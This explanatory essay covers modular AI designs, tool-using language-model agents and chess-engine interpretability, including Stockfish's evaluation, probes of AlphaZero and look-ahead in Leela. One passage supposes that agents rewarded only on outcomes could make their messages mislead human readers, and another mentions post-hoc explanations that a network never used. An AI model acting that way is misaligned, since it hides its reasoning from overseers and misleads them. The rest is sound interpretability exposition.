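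Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, credits module networks with better interpretability and with handling new combinations of familiar parts. They lost ground because each question needed a suitable layout of modules, and some questions, such as "Why is the man smiling?", don't break down into finding and counting. By 2018, networks without such layouts were simpler to train and did about as well as the best module networks on CLEVR, a test with artificial scenes of blocks and balls, answering more than 95 percent of the questions. Large models then learned from images and text on a scale that hand-chosen modules didn't match. Even Luthra, who favors modular designs, accepts that models such as Flamingo and GPT-4 perform very well without them.

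### LeCun's six modules

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious modular design in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how possible actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which prepares the rest for the current task. In simplified form, the actor chooses actions a₁, a₂ and so on to minimize

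C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …, where each new state sₜ = W(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here C is the cost and W is the world model. This resembles a chess engine, with a learned world model in place of the rules and the cost in place of the evaluation. Because the modules are differentiable, the system can also use the chain rule to calculate how changing its actions would change the predicted costs, and so improve a plan before acting on it.

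The world model predicts embeddings instead of images, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, but people can't read its predictions directly. Designers would fix part of the cost module in advance, but another part would be learned. The objection that efficient systems don't keep goals separate from knowledge applies to any parts that are trained together.

Researchers have made the most progress on perception and the world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from video and could then plan simple movements for a robot arm. Gao and colleagues tested WA-JEPA, a 2026 driving system based on the same kind of prediction. It had the highest score of six systems on one open-loop measure and matched the leaders in one closed-loop simulator. In another simulator, which it hadn't trained on, it failed in more than half of the scenes. LeCun left open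 how the configurator would learn to divide a task into steps, and neither system includes a method for this. He has since left Meta to found a company that develops world models.

### Language models that call tools

Modules returned to language AI as tools that the transformer can use. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz asked ChatGPT for 3456 × 3678, which is 12,711,168. The language model wrote a short Python program, a separate module ran it, and the model put the result into a sentence. No amount of training on examples would make a network more reliable than a calculator at multiplication.

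In such a system, designers give the model a written description of each tool and the inputs it takes. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. An *agent* repeats this many times, for example by searching a company's files, editing code and running tests. An agent is a hybrid system, but its designers don't have to fix the order of the steps the way designers of the old translation programs did. The model selects which tool to use next and can react to an unexpected result.

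This also changes how errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would complete 50 independent steps without an error only 36 percent of the time. If tests catch nine in ten errors and the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same 98 percent chance of success, the success rate per step rises to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 99.76 percent. The agent then gets all 50 steps right about 89 percent of the time.

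People can read many more of the messages in these systems than in a single network.

| Message | Form | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| From one transformer layer to the next | Embeddings | Nothing directly |
| From Waymo's encoders to its decoder | Embeddings, objects and road elements | The objects and road elements |
| From LeCun's perception module to his world model | Embeddings | Nothing directly |
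| From a language model to a search engine | A query | All of it |
| From a language model to a code runner | A program | All of it, with effort if it is long |
| From a tool back to the model | Usually text | All of it |
| From one language-model agent to another | Usually text | The words, if not always what the agents use them for |

A log of these messages shows what an agent did but may not show why. If the agent searches for flights and books the third result, people can read the query, the results and the booking. But the model compares the flights internally, and any reasoning it writes down may be incomplete.

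A program written for a Python interpreter is a more dependable message than text written for another agent. The interpreter fixes what the program does, so a model can't gradually give the commands a private meaning and still get the right result. Nothing fixes the meaning of text between agents in this way, so if training rewards only the final outcome, they could come to use ordinary words in ways that work for them but mislead a human reader.

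## What was lost when chess evaluation became a neural network

For nearly three years Stockfish contained the handwritten evaluation as well as the neural network, so people could print both evaluations for the same position. In June 2021 the developer Tomasz Sobczyk extended the engine's "eval" command, which scores a position without searching. His description of the change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), includes an example in which each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. Black has six pawns to White's five, and it is Black's turn.

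### One position, two printouts

The table below shows the handcrafted evaluation's output, but combines the minor terms for individual pieces. The figures are in pawns, and positive totals favor White.

| Term | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | | | −0.73 |
| Imbalance (combinations of pieces) | | | −0.21 |
| Pawn structure | 0.35 | 0.19 | +0.16 |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | −0.18 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
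| Mobility | 0.84 | 0.01 | +0.83 |
| King safety | −0.99 | −0.72 | −0.27 |
| Threats | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| Passed pawns | 0.00 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| Space | 0.61 | 0.24 | +0.37 |
| Total (after rounding) | | | −1.03 |

These are the middlegame values. The engine also calculated endgame values and blended the two sets according to how much material was left. Its final score was −1.00, a one-pawn advantage for Black.

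The network scored the same position +1.54 in White's favor. To explain that number, the command removes each piece in turn, has the network score the position again and prints the difference:

value of a piece = score with the piece − score without it

| Piece | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | d8 +12.4 | g6 −5.04 |
| Rooks | g2 +6.03, b1 +4.81 | h5 −4.02, b7 −3.89 |
| Bishops | e3 +4.79, e2 +4.54 | g7 −3.32, e8 −1.62 |
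| Knight | b6 +3.71 | d6 −4.82 |
| Pawns | e4 +2.33, f3 +1.54, a5 +1.16, d5 +0.55, g5 +0.50 | a6 −1.81, f7 −1.19, b5 −0.91, e7 −0.84, e5 +0.12, h4 +1.17 |

A player can see from the first table that Black's advantages were the extra pawn, a passed pawn and some threats, and that White's mobile pieces made up for much of this. Because the total is a sum, the player can also work out that it would be about −0.24 without the passed-pawn term.

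The second table shows how much the score would change if a given piece were removed. This depends on the whole position, so here White's queen counts for more than twice as much as Black's. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trained a network to predict such removal values. It predicted about 4.5 pawns for a black bishop on g7 when White's pawns blocked it, and 9.5 when it was helping an attack. But a removal value doesn't show why a piece matters. The command also splits the network's score into a material part, −0.57, and a positional part, +2.12. White is ahead because of the positional part, which the command gives only as a single number.

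Some removals also produce positions that can't occur in chess, but the network still scores them. Black's pawn on h4 counts 1.17 in White's favor, presumably because it stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1. Removing the pawn leaves White's king in check on Black's turn, which the rules don't allow.

The removal values also don't add up to the network's score. They total about +16.2, more than ten times the score. If White has an attack worth four pawns that needs both the queen and a rook, removing either piece ends the attack, so each gets credit for all four pawns and the attack counts twice. If two defenders guard the same square, removing either changes little, so neither gets much credit, even though guarding the square matters.

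The two evaluations disagree about who is ahead, and the example doesn't settle which is right. The engine plays much better with the network, so the old evaluation's score of −1.00 may well be wrong. The first table shows exactly how the old evaluation arrived at that score, but it doesn't explain who is actually ahead or why.

### The dispute over the old terms

When Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation, the developer of ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish, objected in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023). He accepted that the network was stronger. But the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched the ones in strategy books, and it was still better than any human. ShashChess switched these factors on and off to imitate players of different levels. He complained that Stockfish's own handicap mode just made random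 errors more often at lower ratings. He also thought players could learn by comparing the two evaluations to see where human understanding ended and the "inhuman" part began.

Das and Chernova (2020) offer some support for the idea that people can learn from readable parts. They argue in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* that explanations drawn from an AI's own model of a task can instruct people and improve their performance. The handicap mode is a weaker argument for keeping the old terms. Nobody in the thread showed that a real beginner plays like an engine without king safety, and Maia-3 now predicts the moves of players at a given rating by learning from their games. The ShashChess developer knew of earlier networks of this kind but thought they took much more time to build.

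Another programmer, who posts as syzygy, answered a similar complaint in *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation* (2024). He pointed out that "handcrafted" doesn't mean people can understand it. A network repeats one kind of calculation, while a complex handcrafted evaluation uses dozens or hundreds of kinds. In both cases, the weights come from an enormous amount of computer testing rather than human intuition.

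The named terms in Stockfish's handwritten evaluation concealed a lot of detail. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists what went into king safety, including the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king, the strength of the king's shelter, the number of pawns around it and a penalty for standing on a side of the board without pawns. Some bonuses and penalties also depended on which pieces were attacking or defending. *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, published by Towards Data Science, reports that many proposed changes to Stockfish just adjusted weights slightly for a small gain in Elo. A programmer could see that a weight was, say, 37 rather than 35, but the only reason for the choice was that 37 had won more games. And as Wentworth argued about labels in general, the name "king safety" did not guarantee that the term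 measured how safe the king was.

But understanding comes in degrees. The chess programmer Uri Blass replied to syzygy that he could at least understand something by reading the old code. When he opened the network's file, he saw gibberish. That comparison wasn't quite fair because, as another programmer noted, a compiled handcrafted evaluation also looks like gibberish. A better comparison is with a version of Stockfish that prints every step of the network's calculation. For the starting position, it lists 512 sums for each side, then 16 numbers, then 32, then the result, but none of these numbers has a name.

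### A line of moves ends in a score

People still write Stockfish's search code, so much of its reasoning remains readable. If a player asks why a capture is bad, the engine can show the reply that refutes it, and the player can try the moves on a board. If the line ends in checkmate or the loss of a queen, the player needs no further explanation.

Most lines end in a quiet position with a score. In the old engine, a player could print the table of terms for that position and for the end of a better line, and see that they differed mostly in, say, mobility. The network's score depends on what it learned from a vast number of training positions, and nobody can trace the score back to particular ones. A player can still follow the search move by move, but the evaluation of the final position may matter more.

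A program could cover up this gap by finding a few continuations that happen to agree with the network's score and presenting them as the reasons. They might persuade a player, but the network didn't use them, so its score would stay the same even if the player refuted them all. People do something similar when they judge from experience and find arguments afterwards. Syzygy made a related point when he wrote that not even Magnus Carlsen understands how Carlsen evaluates positions. A master who played only the moves he could fully justify would probably play worse.

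### Perfect play without a short explanation

Some good moves may be hard to explain whatever kind of program finds them. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) describes a position that could have arisen from a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but only by first moving the king from f2 to g2. This move doesn't give check or advance the pawn that White needs to promote, and the post calls it "a move neither of us understands". A tablebase gives the move without using a neural network.

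The program behind a tablebase is also short and easy to follow, since it only works backwards from checkmate. *An Analogy for Interpretability* uses this to argue that a simple program doesn't guarantee understanding. A person can know the program perfectly and still be surprised by what it does in a particular case.

The king move may still have a short explanation that nobody has found yet. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how the 14-year-old Peter Leko failed to win with a queen against a rook when a computer defended perfectly. He worked out a method in bed that night and beat the computer at breakfast. But that ending has only four pieces, and we have no reason to expect every long win to have a method that a person can remember.

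A fully readable engine could therefore still play moves that nobody understands, so the loss of the old evaluation terms can't explain everything that is mysterious about modern chess. But a tablebase is an extreme case. A network's judgement of an ordinary middlegame might have reasons a person could understand, and several researchers have tried to recover them.

### Sharing a score with Shapley values

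*Shapley values* come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In chess they can divide a score among pieces so that the shares add up. For piece i among n pieces,

share of i = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [score(S with i) − score(S)]

where |S| is the number of pieces in S. This is the same as adding the pieces to the board in every possible order and averaging how much piece i changes the score when it arrives.

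Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, gives an example with white rooks on e4 and e3 and a black queen. He converts the engine's scores into White's chances of winning and keeps both kings on the board throughout.

| Pieces besides the kings | White's chances |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook e3 | 98.0% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
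| Rook e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| Rook e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| All three | 50.0% |

Three pieces can arrive in six orders. The next table shows how many percentage points each piece adds.

| Order of arrival | Rook e4 | Rook e3 | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4, e3, queen | +48.3 | +1.4 | −49.7 |
| e4, queen, e3 | +48.3 | +22.3 | −70.6 |
| e3, e4, queen | +1.7 | +48.0 | −49.7 |
| e3, queen, e4 | +21.7 | +48.0 | −69.7 |
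| queen, e4, e3 | +26.0 | +22.3 | −48.3 |
| queen, e3, e4 | +21.7 | +26.6 | −48.3 |
| Average | +28 | +28 | −56 |

The second rook to arrive adds almost nothing if the queen isn't there yet, because one rook already wins, but it matters much more once she is. The averages add up to zero because the full position and the bare kings both score 50 percent. Simple removal gives +21.7, +22.3 and −49.7, which add up to −5.7.

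In a larger example, White's free rook gets a share of 56 points and Black's trapped rook gets 32. Spinnato also used the method to compare engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish valued a white rook far more than Black's cornered queen, while Leela valued the two about equally.

The method has serious limits. An engine can't score a board without a king, so the king never gets a share, even in Spinnato's example from a famous game where the best move was a quiet king move. When a combination of pieces is illegal, he gives the turn to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, he counts it as a draw. The method is practical for up to about 14 pieces besides the kings. Sobczyk's position has 23, which makes about 8.4 million combinations. The shares also average over boards that look nothing like the game, so they don't show what would happen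 if a piece left the board now. Because Spinnato lets Stockfish search before it scores each position, the shares describe the whole engine and not just its network. He didn't test whether the shares help anyone learn.

Better evidence comes from Breakthrough, a simpler game in which players race to get a piece across the board. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) took positions four half-moves before the end of a game and measured how much credit each method gave to the piece that went on to win. Shapley values were among the best methods, and simple removal was the worst.

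### How far the old terms explain the network

Shapley values can also divide credit among concepts. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used 100,000 positions to fit a weighted sum of Stockfish's 13 handcrafted terms to each evaluation. They then credited each term with part of the variation that the sum explained.

| Term | Handcrafted evaluation | Neural network |
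|---|---|---|
| Material | 57.3% | 41.2% |
| Winnable (how hard the ending is to win) | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| King safety | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| Imbalance | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Passed pawns | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Mobility | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Pálsson and Björnsson report that the old terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's scores. This appears to conflict with their Shapley values for the network, which should add up to the explained share but total about 75 percent. By either figure, the old terms explain a large part of the variation but leave a large part unexplained.

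King safety shows the biggest proportional drop, to less than a quarter of its share in the handcrafted evaluation. The network evidently accounts for attacks on the king, because it evaluates them well, but it does so differently from the handcrafted evaluation. In positions where the two evaluations favored different sides, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handcrafted one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. Without any search, the network also detected forks and pawns about to promote.

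The researchers could trace those exaggerated scores to the king-safety term because the old evaluation listed it separately. The network has no such list, so they could only describe its improvements, not trace them to particular parts. Their method also looks only for weighted sums of the old terms, so it will miss part of what the network does if the network uses the same ideas in a more complicated way.

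### Putting the reasons into words

Language models can explain engine moves fluently and still be wrong about the position, as *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) warns. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether the models' reasons also apply to positions they had not seen. Press and Golubev showed each model positions that followed Stockfish's best move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked for a yes-or-no test that separated the two groups. They then applied the test to new positions, including some where play had started with the best move but a later mistake had lost the advantage.

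The score was the lowest of the accuracies on the three groups. Eight models averaged between 3 and 17 percent. One suggested test was whether each side had a queen and at least one rook, which fitted the examples but had nothing to do with who was ahead.

The models did better, at 17 to 30 percent, when they first built a collection of tests that were true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Most of the collections included tests for a material advantage and the pair of bishops, which were both in the handcrafted evaluation, so the models had in effect begun to rewrite that evaluation to get explanations back. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 60 percent of 232 comparisons, but the margin of error included an even split. Press and Golubev also note that the tests separate good positions from bad ones and don't show how Stockfish reaches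 its evaluations.

Named concepts may also help less during play than players expect. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave language models hints for 100 chess puzzles. Listing the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually made little difference, but describing what to do against the opponent's main replies helped. Puzzles reward exact moves, so concepts may help more in slower positions.

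### What players and developers lost

Engine developers lost a convenient way to correct a single fault by hand. When the old evaluation exaggerated attacks on the king, a programmer could find the term, reduce it and test the result. With a network, developers have to change its inputs or its training and hope that the fault disappears without causing others. They also lost some of the reasons they could give for the engine's evaluations. However, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) calls the old way of writing evaluations tedious trial and error. Developers already relied on test games to judge their changes, so they lost very little of their ability to tell whether the engine had improved.

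For most players the loss is modest too. The last version of Stockfish with the handcrafted evaluation is still available, and it is far stronger than any club player. One user in the 2024 thread missed having the handcrafted evaluation as a coach and wrote that nobody could explain the piece values that replaced it, but he could still use the old version. Players can also get useful advice without being told the reasons for it. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, a study with 20 players and 600 games, advice from a model of human play significantly improved the results of weaker and intermediate players.

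The strongest players lost the most. They already understand the positions where the network's evaluation matches the old terms. They want reasons for the positions where it differs, and the old table is likely to be wrong about those. Cui and colleagues quote a 2026 interview in which Anand said that people can still disagree with an engine but have "lost the ability to explain why".

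## What researchers have found inside chess networks

Removing pieces, or fitting the old terms to a network's scores, explains the network using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers can also study its *activations*, the numbers it computes in each layer between the board and the move. They can record all of these numbers, change any of them and run the network again. If people could work out what the numbers mean, they might recover some of the reasons that were lost when engines gave up the handcrafted evaluation.

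### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good network to study because it trained only on games against itself, without being given human ideas about chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a search for two groups of human concepts in its network. One group came from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, and the other was 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves, such as forks, pins and having both bishops.

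For each concept the researchers trained a *probe*, a small formula that predicts the concept from one layer's activations. Each of the network's 20 main layers outputs 16,384 numbers per position. The probe multiplies each number z by a weight w and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training looks for the weights that give the lowest value of

average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

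The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. The researchers kept the probe simple because a more powerful one could have worked out the concept by itself, and its success would have revealed little about AlphaZero. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured success with

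r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0.

Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, probes could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with more accuracy in later layers, so the network must calculate at least one move ahead without any search. Probes for threats did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones, which suggests that the network uses threats as an intermediate result.

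The probes failed on some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop. Most of the failures involved pawns, which may be due to a limitation of the method. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe that can use only a few numbers may miss information that the network spreads over many squares.

In 12 cases with extreme errors, the probe's estimate of the Stockfish score was more favorable to White than the real score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because its search plays the capture out first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the capture.

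An r² of 0.75 means that a simple formula can recover much of Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations. It doesn't show that AlphaZero evaluates positions as Stockfish did, or that it uses this information to choose a move. A probe may also pick up something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. The researchers acknowledge that probing shows correlation but not causation.

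### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have, and tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

They began with AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They assumed that some concept distinguishes the preferred line, and looked for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

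v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

at every step, where z stands for the activations. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move.

To test whether a candidate concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because activations from human games could represent those concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

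Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles and tried a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per set | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
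| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

The four players together found 13 of 52 moves before studying the concepts and 24 of 52 after. This is encouraging, but one player improved by only a single puzzle. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and since all four players studied the concepts, nobody knows how much they would have improved from practice alone.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, before retreating to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and in one line White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the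 first puzzles for this concept but rejected its move in a later one.

The grandmasters learned from moves, without an explanation. Schut and colleagues related the bishop concept to familiar ones, most strongly to space and recapturing, but the concept is still a list of numbers with some examples attached. Good examples may be enough for players like Anand, but someone who wants to predict AlphaZero's next move needs more.

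The researchers also found some evidence that vectors of this kind influence play. They identified vectors for known strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece. When they added these vectors to the activations, AlphaZero's network solved more puzzles on those themes.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's policy network represents future moves when it runs only once per position. An engine's search explicitly examines the moves that follow a sacrifice, but a network without search might just recognize that the position looks right for one. Leela's network is a transformer with one token per square, like Chessformer, so the researchers could study each square separately.

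Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the strong one got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

Their main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a "corrupted" copy with one detail changed, such as an added or removed piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran the original puzzle again, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the correct move became much less likely, that square must have held information the network needed at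 that stage.

In the example, the changed detail was on h6. Replacing the activations for h6 had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although the rook wouldn't reach it until the third move. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands.

Jenner and colleagues measured these effects in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

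Across the whole set of puzzles, patching the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. If the correct move started at a probability of 50 percent, the first change would lower it to 13 percent and the second to 37 percent.

They also found a route this information takes. Each layer of the network has 24 *heads*, which calculate attention separately, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for pairs of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a far smaller effect. A probe could predict the third move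 with 92 percent accuracy.

This is better evidence than probing alone, because the researchers changed the network's calculation and measured the effect on its output. But they looked only at difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. Their filtering also favored sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other 17 percent.

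*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the same network looks further ahead, using about 2,200 puzzles with seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination square with low accuracy, but still did better than the same probe on a random network. In 609 other puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the network's processing of the squares in one line often made it choose the other.

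Cruz also found that the mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. An explanation that fits one group of positions may therefore be of little use for another.

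### Replacing Leela's layers with readable features

Patching shows where a network keeps important information but not what that information is. A network can represent more features than it has units, so a single unit may help represent several unrelated features, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these features in BT4, a different Leela network.

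Each of BT4's 15 layers has an attention step and a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. For every step, Lin and colleagues trained a replacement that produces nearly the same output from a few features. In simplified form, the replacement for a feed-forward step calculates

features = the 30 largest values of W₁x + b₁, with all others set to zero

output ≈ W₂ · features + b₂

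The input x has 1,024 numbers per square, and there are 16,384 possible features. Only 30 features are active at once, so each is more likely to represent one recognizable thing. The replacements for the attention steps also show which other squares a feature uses information from.

Three chess players, rated from just over 1000 to over 2100, scored samples of features from 1 to 5 on how complex each feature seemed and how consistent the situations were in which it became active.

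| What the players rated | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Features from feed-forward steps | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Features from attention steps | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| The network's original units | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The features were clearly easier to interpret than the units. Lin and colleagues then wrote exact rules for 21 of them and tested the rules by computer. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and *recall* is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. Six of the 21 show the range:

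| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| The square where the network's preferred move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares of the same color as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square from which the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

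The simplest features match their descriptions almost perfectly. The tactical ones, which would be more useful in an explanation, match less well. The feature in the last row doesn't activate in nine out of ten cases that fit its rule, and a third of its activations are in cases that don't fit. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network divides such ideas more finely than their rules do. If so, a label like "mate threat" is only roughly right, and Wentworth's warning about labels applies too.

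Lin and colleagues also traced an unusual mistake by BT4, which solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles without search. White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 percent.

Some of their findings make sense in chess terms. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7. When they blocked three features that carry this information from d3 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to about 23 percent. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When they copied it onto h7, as if a rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9 percent.

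The mistake came from a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability to 91.7 percent. Leaving it on the board and switching off the feature raised the probability almost as much, to 90.6 percent.

Lin and colleagues' explanation of why the pawn feature lowers the probability of the mate is less convincing. They think the pawn leads the network to treat the position as secure, partly because it protects the queen on h3, and that this makes the network less likely to act. But when they tested this by changing a feature related to queen exchanges, the probability of the mate rose by less than four percentage points, compared with about 62 when they switched off the pawn feature. Most of the pawn feature's effect must therefore come from something other than the queen-exchange feature.

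### Correct moves that late layers override

A look-ahead mechanism in a chess network does not always determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and found thousands of positions where the mechanism did not.

They used a method called the *logit lens*. Normally, only the last layer's activations reach the output stage, which turns them into a probability for each move. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's activations straight to the output stage, skipping the later layers. This shows roughly which move the network would play if it stopped there. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then checkmating with a rook.

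| Layer (counting from 0) | Knight to g3 (correct) | Queen to g1, check | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final output | 88% | under 1% | under 1% |

From layer to layer, the network favours the right move, then a tempting but losing check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the right move again. On average, later layers still play much better. In a tournament between the layers, a player using layer 10 reached a rating of 1082, one using layer 13 reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268.

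Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzles* for those where the correct solution appears in a middle layer but the network finally chooses another move. Using Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 46 percent end in checkmate. In 68 percent, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

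Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions to see whether look-ahead had failed, and found it clearly still working, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 again made the correct move less likely, often by more than removing all the others did. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

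In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's other output, its value estimate, was also higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In 63 percent, the logit lens still gave the right solution after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have changed the answer.

Since so many of the lost moves were sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play. They used terms from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation to measure what each layer favors:

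preference = sum over legal moves of probability × change in the term

Suppose a layer gives 80 percent probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 hundredths of a pawn, and 20 percent to a move that worsens it by 30. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2. The early and middle layers favored moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

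To test whether this shift caused the override, the researchers *steered* the network. They worked out which direction in the activations made the network care more about reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed layer 13 the opposite way:

new activations = old activations − 0.5 × typical size × direction

The researchers chose the term, the layer and the strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. On that set, the share the network solved rose from 88.6 percent to about 92.4 percent. It gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles that had played no part in the choice. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

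This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the overrides. But steering also solved 34 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. It probably makes sacrifices more attractive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them depend on one. It might not help in ordinary games, where Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-trained network became weaker. Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the exact parts of the network that implement the preference, and they tested steering on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

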